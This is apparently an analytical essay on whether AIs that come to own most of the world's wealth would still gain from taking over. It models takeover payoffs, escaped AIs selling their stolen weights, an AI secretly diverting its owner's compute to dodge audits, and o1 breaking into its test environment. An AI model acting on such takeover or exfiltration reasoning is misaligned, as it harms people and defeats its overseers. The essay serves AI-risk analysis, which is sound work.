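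For Barnett's argument, the useful measure is how much of the world's wealth an AI can already spend on its own goals. Suppose an AI runs a data centre for a human owner and wants to calculate digits of pi. If the owner audits it closely, it can't use the machines for pi, and the whole data centre counts toward h. If the owner never looks and the AI secretly spends half the computing time on pi, then half of the data centre is effectively the AI's already. Takeover would gain it only the other half and remove the risk of being caught. So humans can legally own everything while holding only a small share in practice. This is hardly the peaceful outcome Barnett has in mind, though, since the AI is stealing and could lose everything in an audit.

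Switches of the kind Trammell and Ho describe would instead keep h large but let humans destroy part of the prize during a fight, which would make takeover less profitable.

### Becoming able to take over before becoming rich

The first AIs able to attempt takeover may own nothing, and Barnett's argument doesn't apply until they grow rich. That could take a long time, depending on how fast AI wealth grows compared with human wealth.

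Suppose the law lets AIs own property and they start with 1% of the world's wealth. Their wealth grows by 30% a year and human wealth by 5%. After t years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is

(1/99) × (1.30/1.05)^t

The human share is 10% when this ratio reaches 9, which takes about 32 years.

| Years from the start | Human share | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.0 times |
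| 11 | 90% | 1.7 times |
| 22 | 50% | 2.9 times |
| 32 | 10% | 4.7 times |
| 43 | 1% | 8.2 times |

The human share takes nearly 38 years to fall below about 3%, the level below which a takeover would no longer be worthwhile for AIs with a 99% chance of winning and 2% damage. Until then, the AIs would hold back only if they were too weak to win or had some other reason not to try. After ten years they would own about 8% of the world's wealth, and an attempt would be worthwhile if their chance of winning were just over 8%.

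The result depends heavily on the starting point and the growth rates. If AIs began with 0.001% of wealth instead of 1%, the human share would take 64 years to fall to 10%. If AI wealth doubled every year, it would take between 10 and 11 years. If human wealth grew by 15% a year, it would take 55 years, and if it grew as fast as AI wealth, the human share would never fall. Humans could presumably match that growth by buying shares in the same businesses that AIs invest in. They would fall behind only if they spent more of their income or couldn't get into the best investments. Trammell and Patel show that small investors are already shut out of some of the best investments. In the United States, private companies, which most people can't buy shares in, now hold 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

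The example understates Barnett's case because it compares what the AIs own today with what they could seize today, while an AI that cares about the distant future would also count what it expects to own later. In the tenth year it could attack, or it could wait another 33 years and own 99% lawfully. A patient AI might well prefer to wait, but it would need to be confident that no government would cancel its property rights in the meantime and that it would still be around to benefit. Lermen points out that humans may replace an AI that defers to them with a newer one. An AI that expected to be obsolete in two years would gain little from what its successors would own in thirty.

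### What an escaped AI carries with it

AIs might not wait for a legislature to grant them property rights. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that misaligned AIs might argue for legal rights or copy themselves out of their developers' data centres. An escaped AI might control a lot of wealth even though it would legally own nothing.

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine that a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Alice may be able to compete with Alpha, even though Alpha has between a hundred and a million times more resources, because Alice takes valuable intellectual property with it. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. That is only 0.01% of the fund's money, but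 the employee also knows its secret trading strategies, which other funds would pay for, and so may be taking closer to 10% of its value. Alice similarly takes its own weights, the numbers that training produced and that make it work. Anyone who has them can run the product that Alpha spent a trillion dollars to train.

They then estimate what a rival company, Beta, would pay for a copy. They assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition between two sellers halves the profits, and that Beta gets between 10% and 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from their assumptions, but the most favourable assumptions give $750 billion, not $1.5 trillion. If AI made up most of the economy by then, a share of that market would be a noticeable fraction of the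 world's wealth.

Ben Pace, a commenter, objected that two sellers can undercut each other until neither makes much profit, so a second copy might be worth far less than half the value of a monopoly. Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this would turn out, and that under perfect competition the price of software would fall very low. Alice might also struggle to get paid, since Beta would be buying stolen goods from an AI it had reason to distrust.

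Other commenters think counting resources at all is a mistake. Donald Hobson says money or weapons one party controls on paper can end up serving another, and that taking over the world might require only a scientific insight and common lab equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo cites Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso, who conquered far larger populations with small forces. If they are right, an AI's small share of the world's wealth is weak evidence that it couldn't win.

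Barnett's argument seems particularly weak for an escaped AI. Such an AI could use what it earned from its weights to pay for an attack, so its chance of winning would be higher than its lack of legal wealth suggests. But it would have little reason to count on keeping those earnings, since no court would protect them and the authorities would be looking for the AI. Nearly all of the world's wealth would also still belong to others.

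### One AI or all of them

The growth example treats the AIs as a group acting against humans. A single AI acting against everyone could also take the other AIs' wealth.

In the 32nd year of the example, AIs own 90% of the world's wealth and humans own 10%. Suppose ten AIs with different goals own 9% each. Before any losses from the fighting, each AI's share would rise from 9% to 10% if all ten took human property and divided it equally, while a single AI that defeated everybody else would go from 9% to 100%. If the fight again destroys 2% of the world's wealth and the losers keep nothing, the group would need about a 92% chance of winning to make the attempt worthwhile, while the single AI would need only about 9%. With a hundred AIs owning 0.9% each, a lone attacker would need less than 1%.

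A further fall in the human share would hardly change the chance of winning that a lone attacker needs to make takeover profitable. If the human share fell from 10% to 1% and the ten AIs divided the difference equally, each would own 9.9%, and a lone attacker would need about a 10% chance instead of 9%. Its real chance might still be well under 9%, because nine rivals about as capable as it is would resist along with the humans. For the ten AIs acting together, the same fall in the human share would make takeover unprofitable even if they were certain to win.

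It may be hard to tell which of these situations applies, because AIs are hard to count. A developer can run a million copies of the same model, each with its own bank account. The copies are effectively one owner if they all have the same goal for the world, but a million rivals if each aims only to enrich itself, and property records would look the same either way. If AIs owned 90% of the world's wealth, they might be a single potential attacker that could gain only the remaining 10%, or a million potential attackers that could each gain nearly everything but would have very little chance of succeeding.

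## How much the remaining human share would be worth to an AI

The calculations so far treat every unit of wealth as equally valuable to an AI, following Barnett's third premise, that the gain is proportional to the human share. Few people value money this way. Someone with $1 million would usually refuse a coin toss that either doubled it or took it all, even though the toss costs nothing on average. If an AI's goal gave it a similar attitude, it might leave human property alone at odds that would lead another AI to attack.

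### Three kinds of goal

A goal is linear in resources if each extra unit adds the same amount of value. For example, the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible is roughly linear if each unit of energy yields the same number of digits. Economists call an agent with a linear goal risk-neutral because it judges a gamble only by its average result.

If an AI's goal has diminishing returns, each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before. The usual example is a logarithmic goal, for which every doubling of resources adds the same value. Going from 1% of the world's wealth to 2% is then worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. An AI with such a goal is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to a gamble with the same average outcome.

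A goal is satiable if, beyond some point, more resources add nothing. An AI that wants only to keep one museum open for a thousand years needs enough money to do that, plus a reserve. A goal may look satiable and still leave some use for more resources, as with Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. But another count is worth very little to that AI, and it would be foolish to risk the paperclips for one.

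### The same gamble with different goals

As a hypothetical example, suppose AIs acting together own 90% of the world's wealth and humans own 10%. An attack has a 95% chance of success, and failure would leave the AIs with 0.1% of the total. For simplicity, assume the fight destroys nothing and humans produce nothing worth having.

If the AIs have a linear goal, the values are simply their expected shares:

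Staying within the law: 0.90

Attacking: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.95005

They attack. If they have a logarithmic goal, the value of a share is its natural logarithm, which is 0 for the whole world's wealth and negative for anything less:

Staying within the law: ln 0.90 = −0.105

Attacking: 0.95 × ln 1 + 0.05 × ln 0.001 = 0.05 × (−6.908) = −0.345

The AIs don't attack, because not attacking has the higher value, −0.105. They value the gamble the same as owning 71% of the world's wealth for certain, so at these odds they would attack only if humans owned more than 29%.

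The next table gives the chance of success above which each kind of AI would attack. The top row corresponds to the tenth year of the earlier growth example, when AIs own about 8% of the world's wealth.

| Human share | Linear goal | Logarithmic goal |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.85% |

Barnett's third premise is nearly true for the logarithmic AIs as well, since the last 10% is worth about ten and a half times as much to them as the last 1%. The columns differ because the logarithmic AIs would lose more from a failed takeover, relative to what they could gain from a successful one. When humans own 10%, the linear AIs stand to lose nine times what they could gain, and the logarithmic AIs about 65 times. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the case against takeover, and they help most in the early years, when AIs own little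 and a linear goal would give them hardly any reason to hold back.

The result also depends on how much the AIs would keep if a takeover failed. If they could expect to keep more than about 12% of the world's wealth, those with logarithmic utility would attack in the 10% case too. If they would be left with nothing, the formula would break down, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. They would refuse any option that carried a chance of ruin, and since obeying the law also carries some chance of ruin, they would have no acceptable option.

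The museum AI is the easiest to deter, because once it safely owns what the museum needs, no human share is large enough to tempt it. But if it thought governments had a 10% chance of confiscating its money, a takeover with a 5% chance of failure might seem safer than leaving them in power.

### Paying an AI that has little use for more

The philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to have diminishing returns on purpose, so that humans could afford to pay a misaligned one to cooperate. They recommend a utility function that levels off:

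u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α controls how quickly extra money stops mattering. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and no amount of money has a utility above 1.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe and gets nothing if it fails. If its goal is linear, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. If it has the levelled-off function and thinks humans are 51% likely to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough. An AI whose α is 10,000 times smaller would want about $3.94 million, still far less than half the universe.

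The size of the human share hardly matters to an AI that values a modest sum almost as much as everything. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of being paid the modest sum to a 50% chance of taking everything, however much "everything" includes, but it would prefer a 52% chance of taking everything to the 51% chance of payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be more confident of winning than of being paid, and they expect the method to work mainly on the less powerful AIs that come before. Barnett's argument applies mainly to AIs with linear goals, because the size of the prize decides whether they would attempt a takeover.

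### Which kind of goal an AI would have

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives several reasons to expect AIs to keep seeking more resources. One is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which found during a test of hacking skill that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It got into the system running the test and restarted the program in a way that gave it the answer.

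That episode shows persistence at a task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. Programs trained to win also don't always take every gain available. A commenter on the post gives the example of HexHex, a program for the board game Hex, which can play carelessly once a win is assured because its training rewarded only the win.

Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that contentment is unstable, because an agent that accepts any good enough result might build a successor that maximizes, since the successor's results would also be good enough. This may be right about such agents, but Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and whose utility levels off as its resources grow. This AI would have reason to avoid building a successor whose utility rises linearly with resources, because the successor would take gambles that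 the AI thinks are terrible. They add that the AI's preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit it as they could the driver in Omohundro's example.

Yudkowsky also suggests that training might leave an AI with a hundred different desires, of which at least one would probably have no limit. One such desire would make the AI want all the Sun's energy, but would not be enough to make it gamble for that energy. Suppose a satiable goal, which the AI has already achieved, makes up 99% of its utility, and a linear goal makes up the other 1%. With 90% of the world's wealth, its utility is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.999. A successful attack would raise this to 1, and a failed one would reduce it almost to 0, so the AI would need a chance of winning above 99.9%, compared with 90% for a purely linear AI.

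Some experimental evidence suggests that training can influence an AI's attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an AI that gets steeply diminishing value from money and computing power, and trained four language models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. They then asked the models to choose between gambles. In one choice, a model with $70,000 could take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and would lose the $70,000 if the gamble failed. The intended answer was the smaller, more likely gain.

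All four models gave mostly cautious answers when the description was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models did almost as well without it, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on questions close to the borderline and strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

The bank balances in these experiments were imaginary, and none of the models had a chance to take over anything. Thornley, who also worked on the experiments, and MacAskill admit that choosing among gambles worth $100,000 is very different from having a real opportunity to rule the world. An AI that already wanted vast resources and knew it was in training might also fake the cautious answers. The results still give some reason to think developers could influence which column of the table an AI belongs in, but they are weak evidence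 about which column a misaligned superintelligence would end up in if nobody tried to influence it.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone. He imagines an AI building a Dyson shell, a vast set of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a hole in the shell for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can easily spare it.

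Commenters objected that Arnault gives a lot to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. But he chooses the causes, and an AI that gives human welfare no weight has no reason to choose humanity. The argument also doesn't require the AI's goal to be linear in resources. Even for an AI with a logarithmic goal that owned the rest of the Sun's output, Earth's sunlight would have a small positive value. If taking the light had no downside, only an AI whose goals were already completely satisfied would have no reason to take it.

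Even a very small risk can outweigh this gain. If taking the sunlight gave a linear AI a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything it has, the expected loss would be 10 parts in ten billion, more than twice what the AI would gain. It breaks even at a risk of about one in 2.2 billion. A logarithmic AI that would be left with 0.1% of its resources after failure breaks even at about one in 15 billion. One commenter suggested that a superintelligence could hardly be this sure that it wasn't in a simulation testing whether it would spare its creators.

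However, sparing humans might be risky too. They could build a rival AI, for instance, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that rival destroying the first AI would be reason enough to get rid of them. With so little sunlight at stake, the decision depends almost entirely on which of the two risks is larger. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is therefore less useful to either side than it looks.

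In the comments on the post, Barnett pointed out that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but doesn't, because even a cheap invasion would cost more than it gained. An AI would similarly have to gain more from killing humans for their atoms than it would lose by fighting them, and other raw materials are abundant. Other commenters answered that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, and to kill everyone before anyone could resist, so it would lose approximately nothing. Barnett agreed that an AI would do it if it would lose exactly nothing, but he doubted that this would be the case, partly because he expects people to develop defences as the technology arrives.

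The two arguments also apply at different times. An AI that can build a shell around the Sun without anyone's permission has presumably taken over already, so it could take the last of the sunlight without starting a war. Barnett is writing about an AI that still has to decide whether to start one. Humans might therefore own too little to provoke a takeover and still lose all of it if a takeover happened for some other reason.

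### Earth as the place to start from

An AI building a Dyson shell would almost certainly put its first mines, power stations and chip factories on Earth. At that stage, Earth's land, energy and metals would be nearly everything within its reach, so human property would be far more useful to it then than after it had spread through the solar system.

A small human share of the world's wealth could still include a lot of land, because the share is measured at market prices. If AI companies came to be worth a thousand times as much as all of today's assets, people's homes and farms could become a tiny fraction of the world's wealth even if people kept all of them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about negotiated settlements between humans and AIs calculates that housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5% of the world's land.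 That seems slightly high for all land, since eight billion people at that density would need about 6 million square kilometres, or roughly 4%, but it is about right if deserts and ice sheets are excluded. Farming takes far more space, about a third of all land at present.

In Barnett's example, humans own 0.001% of all wealth. The same fraction of the world's land is about 1,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of London. For humans to own so little of the wealth and still have enough land to live on, land would have to become very cheap compared with everything else.

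Cheap land would be some evidence that AIs had little use for it. If an AI could earn more from a field than the farmer does, it could offer to buy the field, and competition between AIs would push up the price, raising the human share of wealth. But humans also need breathable air and a tolerable climate, which they can't sell. An AI that wanted to run its factories as hot and dirty as possible would have to grow more slowly to keep the planet habitable, and no measure of human wealth would include that lost growth. So an AI could gain more from controlling Earth than the value of human property suggests, particularly at the beginning.

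### What a delay would cost

One way to value early resources is by how much time they would save. Suppose AI wealth grows by 30% a year, as in the earlier example, and humans hold 10% of the resources that an AI could use for growth. Seizing them would let the AI reach any given level of wealth about five months sooner. If humans held half, seizing their share would save a little over two and a half years.

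Five months could matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to finish something by next summer. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would hurry for a different reason, because distant galaxies are moving away from us as space expands, and the later a spacecraft leaves, the fewer of them it can ever reach. A commenter on the sunlight post argued that having more energy early would let an AI launch probes in time to reach star systems it would otherwise miss.

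In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how many galaxies a delay would put out of reach. He assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the most widely accepted model predicts. On that assumption, something leaving now at close to the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies. About three of these drop out of reach every year, or about one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and waiting about a billion years would lose a fifth.

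Ord concludes that a civilization should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of success by even one part in five billion. The same reasoning applies to a patient AI with a linear goal. If it expects to reach nearly all of those galaxies anyway, saving five months is worth about one part in 12 billion of its eventual resources. It should not fight humans for their resources if fighting adds more than a one-in-12-billion risk of losing everything. Even a century's head start would justify a risk of only about one in 50 million.

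An AI that plans further ahead has less reason to take human resources on Earth, as long as it is confident that it will eventually reach the galaxies. But it may not be confident if it has a rival. If two AIs are racing for the same galaxies, the one that leaves five months later might lose half of them to the other, and the extra energy from human power stations could then be worth a serious risk.

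The calculation also assumes that humans stay on Earth and claim nothing beyond it. If they instead owned 10% of the companies that settle other galaxies, and courts still enforced their shares, they would be entitled to the equivalent of two billion galaxies. Taking their property would increase the AI's final holdings by a ninth, and a linear AI with a 95% chance of winning would attack, as it did in the worked example. Humans who kept the whole Earth but claimed nothing else would be asking a patient AI to give up much less than humans who owned a few per cent of everything it would ever build.

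## Whether fighting gets cheaper as humans get poorer

Barnett's argument depends on takeover staying expensive as the human share of wealth falls. The threshold formula built in this assumption by using the same chance of winning and the same damage whether humans owned half the world's wealth or 1% of it. But humans who own less can presumably put up less of a fight, because weapons, guards and bunkers cost money. If the cost of beating them falls as fast as the value of their property, takeover could stay worthwhile however little they own.

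### A cost with two parts

Suppose an AI expects a takeover to lose it a fraction c + kh of the world's total wealth, counting both the damage and the risk of failure. (The formula is another illustration, and the figures in it are invented.) The first part, c, stays the same however little humans own. The second part is proportional to the human share. If k is 0.5, the AI expects to lose an extra 50 cents for every dollar of human property it goes after. Since it gains h, takeover pays when

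h > c + kh

or, if k is less than 1,

h > c / (1 − k)

With c = 0.01 and k = 0.5, the AI attacks only if humans own more than 2% of total wealth. If they own 10%, the AI would lose 6% of total wealth by fighting and gain 10%. If they own 1%, it would lose 1.5% to gain 1%.

| c | k | Human share above which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
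| 0 | 0.5 | any share |
| 0.01 | 1 or more | none |

The top row is roughly the earlier example, in which the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the fight destroyed 2%. The fifth row is a problem for Barnett's argument, because an AI that loses 50 cents for each dollar it takes, and nothing else, profits from the last dollar just as it did from the first. Unless taking a dollar of human property costs at least a dollar, his argument works only if some large enough cost remains when humans are poor. To protect a human share of 1% when k is 0.5, c has to be at least 0.5% of the world's wealth.

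Some formal work on takeover simply assumes a loss of this kind. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) describes an AI that earns the same reward in every period until humans shut it down. It can end that danger by seizing control, which always succeeds but brings a one-time loss. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, meaning that it values a reward next period at 99% of the same reward now. By his formulas, it should seize control if the loss is less than about 49 periods' worth of reward. Human wealth is not part of the calculation, because the AI seizes control to avoid shutdown. Making humans poorer would matter only if it also made them easier to beat or less likely to try to shut the AI down.

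### Costs that might remain

Humans with 1% of the world's wealth might not be poor in absolute terms. In the earlier growth example, their share reaches 1% after 43 years, when they are about eight times as rich as at the start. They could afford more weapons than they have today, and might still have today's nuclear arsenals.

But total wealth in that example has grown about 800-fold. A fight that destroyed property equal to all the world's initial wealth would destroy only about 0.12% of the new total, or an eighth of the human share. A fixed amount of damage therefore matters less as the AIs get richer. The loss from a failed takeover doesn't shrink relative to total wealth, because an AI that fails loses its own fortune, which has also grown. Even with damage of only 0.12%, the AIs should not fight if their chance of failure is above about 0.9%.

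So the best candidate for c is probably the AI's small chance of losing everything, which could remain even if humans were poor. They might have a hidden way of shutting the AI down, or an old weapon that it failed to find. Donald Hobson suggests that conquest might take only a scientific insight and common lab equipment. If so, humans with little money could afford to attack too. Other AIs might side with the humans, or rob the attacker while it was busy.

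Another cost depends more on how many people there are than on what they own. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that even without resistance, a victor usually has to spend something to find and extract the spoils. If eight billion people owned 0.001% of the world's wealth, collecting it all would mean taking a small amount from each of them. Collecting it would be much cheaper if they kept it in three banks.

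An AI might also lose whatever humans would have kept producing, as in Thompson's model, or weaken the property rules that protect its own wealth.

### How the costs might disappear

The main reason to expect c to fall close to zero is that human wealth would become easier to steal. *AGI and War* argues that once AIs do the work, humans will live off their property instead of their labour, which is much harder to steal.

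Ownership of property is also largely a matter of records. If AIs run the banks, the land registries and the police, they might expropriate people by changing some entries in a database and ignoring the complaints. This would take little effort, but the AIs might not survive the response. They could prevent a response by first disarming everyone who might mount one, but then they would in effect have taken over already.

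A takeover might also happen without violence. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* imagines AIs inventing an ideology as virulent as communism. If the soldiers and officials who could have resisted came to believe in it, there would be little fighting or damage. Honest persuasion wouldn't count as takeover in the sense used here, but a campaign of fraud would. The fraud could still fail if somebody exposed it early.

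AIs would probably become more capable as they became richer, so the chance that an attack fails should fall over time along with the human share of wealth. Whether an attack becomes more worthwhile depends on which falls faster. In the growth example, the human share drops from 10% to 1% in about 11 years. An AI that would just break even on an attack at the start would have to cut its expected losses by nine-tenths to break even at the end. A new weapon might do that very quickly. But the last risks may be the hardest to remove, because they come from things the AI doesn't know about.

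### Turning spending into victory

Economists who study conflict usually try to derive the cost of fighting from what each side decides to spend. Their basic tool is the contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on fighting into its share of the spoils or its chance of winning. In the simplest version, if the AI spends A and humans spend H, the AI's chance is

A / (A + H)

If the AI spends twice as much as humans, it wins two times out of three.

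Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, describe two common refinements. One raises each side's spending to a power m, which measures how decisive an advantage in spending is. A side that outspends its opponent by 99 to 1 has a 99% chance of winning when m is 1, about 91% when m is 0.5, and 99.99% when m is 2. The other makes each dollar count for more when spent by a side with an edge, such as better technology. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the same formulas to lawsuits and lobbying, where each side spends money to persuade a judge or a politician. An AI that tried to take human property through corrupt courts would also be in a contest, though a less destructive one.

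Nobody knows which version would describe a fight between humans and AIs. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) reported that they knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from data, even for ordinary human conflicts. The functions are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

### The paradox of power

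In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that the poorer side in a struggle often improves its position, because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. He suggests that this helps explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

The version of the model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas' survey shows why this happens. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their combined output goes into a common pool, and the contest function determines each side's share. Suppose the AI has 60 units and humans have 40, with equally good weapons and workers and m equal to 1. Each side does best by spending 25 units on fighting, and they split the remaining 50 units of output equally. Humans start with less but end up level because they put 25 of their 40 units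 into fighting, while the AI puts in 25 of its 60.

Both sides fight over a common stock of output, and the poorer side's production is a small part of it. The poorer side can therefore gain more by fighting for a share of what the richer side produces than by producing more itself. Once it has less than a third of the richer side's resources, it stops producing and puts all its resources into fighting.

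Small countries have sometimes beaten much larger ones. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) mention Vietnam, and their laboratory experiments gave the theory some support. But the United States could leave Vietnam and remain the richest country in the world. If losing means destruction, as it might for a rich AI, the rich side has a stronger reason to spend as much as it needs to win.

### Humans with 1% in a contest

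The same model can show what would happen if humans held 1% of all resources and AIs, acting together, held 99%. (The calculation below is an illustration, with m still equal to 1.)

Humans put their whole 1% into fighting. If the AI spends A, it gets a fraction A / (A + 0.01) of the output, and the output is whatever the AI hasn't spent:

AI's result = A / (A + 0.01) × (0.99 − A)

The AI ends up with the most when A is 0.09. It then gets 90% of an output of 0.90, or 81% of the original total, compared with the 99% it would have had in peace. Humans end up with 9%, nine times what they started with. They choose to fight because, at this point, another dollar put into production would bring them 10 cents, while a dollar put into fighting brings them about $8.

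For any human share up to 25%, the AI ends with (1 − √h)² of the original total.

| Human share | AI's spending on fighting | AI's result after a contest | AI's result in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.6% | 46.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 9% | 81% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 99.999% |

Fighting does get cheaper as humans get poorer, but the property the AI could take from them shrinks faster. When the human share of wealth falls from 1% to 0.01%, that property shrinks 100-fold, while the AI's loss from fighting falls only ninefold, from 18% to about 2%. This result doesn't depend on a fixed cost of fighting. Beating humans who owned nothing would cost the AI nothing, but at every human share above zero, the AI does worse by fighting than by leaving them alone. Barnett's premise about cost is therefore true in this model.

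A superintelligence would probably have better weapons than humans, so suppose each dollar it spends on fighting is worth 1,000 of theirs. The AI then spends about 0.3% of the total and ends with about 98.4%, while the human share falls from 1% to 0.3%. It would still have been better off keeping the 99% it had in peace. Fighting would also cost the AI less if outspending the humans were more decisive. With equal weapons and m equal to 2, the AI ends with 90.5% instead of 81%, which is still well below 99%.

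### What the contest assumes

These results depend most on the assumption that humans use up everything they own in the fight. That leaves the AI nothing to capture, so it can't end with more than the 99% of wealth it already had, however good its weapons are. Even a war that uses up little of its wealth therefore leaves it worse off.

Not all property can be used up in fighting. People can sell their shares to buy drones, but they can't turn a mountain or a river into ammunition, and the drones' sellers would still have the money. Suppose humans can put only half of their 1% into fighting, and the other half stays in the pool. An AI with equal weapons would still lose heavily, ending with 86% of the total instead of the 99% it would have in peace. An AI whose spending was 1,000 times as effective would end with about 99.05%, a slight gain. The AI breaks even at an advantage of about 800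 to 1. For the argument to protect humans from a far stronger AI, humans would have to be able to destroy or use up most of what the AI wants before it could take it.

The model also covers only one round. If the resources are a year's income, humans can burn the income and still leave behind the land and machines that would produce more next year. Fighting would leave an AI with the 1,000-to-1 advantage worse off by about 0.6% of total income in the first year. But it would have about a 99.7% chance of winning. If the winner then kept everything for good, the AI's expected income in later years would be about 99.7% of the total instead of 99%, and it would be ahead by the end of the second year. An AI with equal weapons would never catch up, because it would have a 10% chance of losing everything.

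Another difficulty is that the two sides can't both stay unarmed in this kind of contest, where success depends on the ratio of their spending. Hirshleifer shows that if neither spends anything, either could win the whole prize by spending a penny. The 99% in the comparison is therefore available only if some law or understanding protects property without each side having to arm. Without one, the AI would have to spend on weapons whether or not it wanted human property, and the loss in the table would result from the lack of law. The table compares a world with such protection to one without it, so an AI deciding whether to attack would have to judge whether attacking would move it from the first to the second.

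For many conflicts, he prefers a contest function based on the difference between the two sides' spending. A side that spends nothing then keeps some chance of success, so both sides may stay unarmed, or the weaker may give up. In one of his examples, the stronger side values the prize at 400 and the weaker at 100. The stronger spends about 66, and the weaker spends nothing but still gets 7% of the prize. He thinks this form suits wars in which fighters can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted, while the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information.

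A superintelligence wouldn't get tired and might leave humans few places to hide. This supports the ratio form, in which humans have no reason to surrender. But humans who believed resistance was hopeless might surrender anyway to save their lives. The AI would then capture their property undamaged, and the assumption that protects humans most in the model would be false.

### Robbing the weakest first

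Treating humans as a single side is also a simplification, because an AI might prefer to rob them one at a time and use what it takes from the weakest to prepare for the strong. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) examines this possibility by adapting the "jungle" model of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In the original model, people differ in strength and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Fighting uses up no resources, and the weak can't form alliances.

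In the fuller version of Gans's model, an AI enters the jungle with no property and no strength, and must spend property on each increase in strength. It will rob everyone if, at every step, the next person owns more than the AI must spend on the extra strength, and the AI has already taken enough to cover that spending. The AI must therefore be able to rob its first victim without spending anything, though Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI getting its start through persuasion or trade.

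Suppose 100 people, ranked from weakest to strongest, have $1 each. The extra strength an AI needs to rob the first costs nothing, the second 1 cent, the third 2 cents, and so on up to 99 cents for the last. The AI robs all of them, collecting $100 and spending $49.50. If each person has only 10 cents, the AI stops after the tenth, because robbing the eleventh would cost as much as it brought in. The other 90 are safe, even though they are just as poor as the ten it robbed. But if the cost of strength also fell by 90%, the AI would again rob all 100.

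So, as in the cost formula, poverty protects people in the jungle only if strength doesn't get cheaper as they get poorer. Even if humans own too little to make taking over the world worthwhile, there might still be millions of people whom an AI could rob at a profit, for example by emptying badly secured accounts.

The order in which owners are robbed matters more if several AIs compete. Suppose ten AIs own 9.9% of the world's wealth each and humans own 1%. An AI that took the human share without loss would have 10.9%, about a tenth more than any rival. If it then fought one rival and both spent in proportion to their wealth, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to only 52% if m were 1, but to 72% if m were 10. Hirshleifer mentions a classic set of military equations in which the larger force is certain to win, and under those equations the AI that held the human 1% would be certain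 to beat its rival. An AI might therefore accept losses far greater than the value of the human property to gain an advantage in a later fight. Its nine rivals would have the same reason to stop it, but the jungle model leaves out alliances.

### An AI that can't trust its own agents

Gans also argues that an AI might choose not to become strong enough to rob anybody. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that an AI that wants paperclips, for example, could become stronger only by building a second AI that wants power.

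The second AI would be stronger than the first and want something different. It would take all the resources it could, including its creator's, and use them to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, for the same reason that humans who built a paperclip AI might end up with nothing. If the paperclip AI is clever enough to foresee this, it won't build the power-seeking AI. It can safely build research specialists, because they can't take its resources by force, and they would also refuse to build a power-seeker. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that humans would be no worse off.

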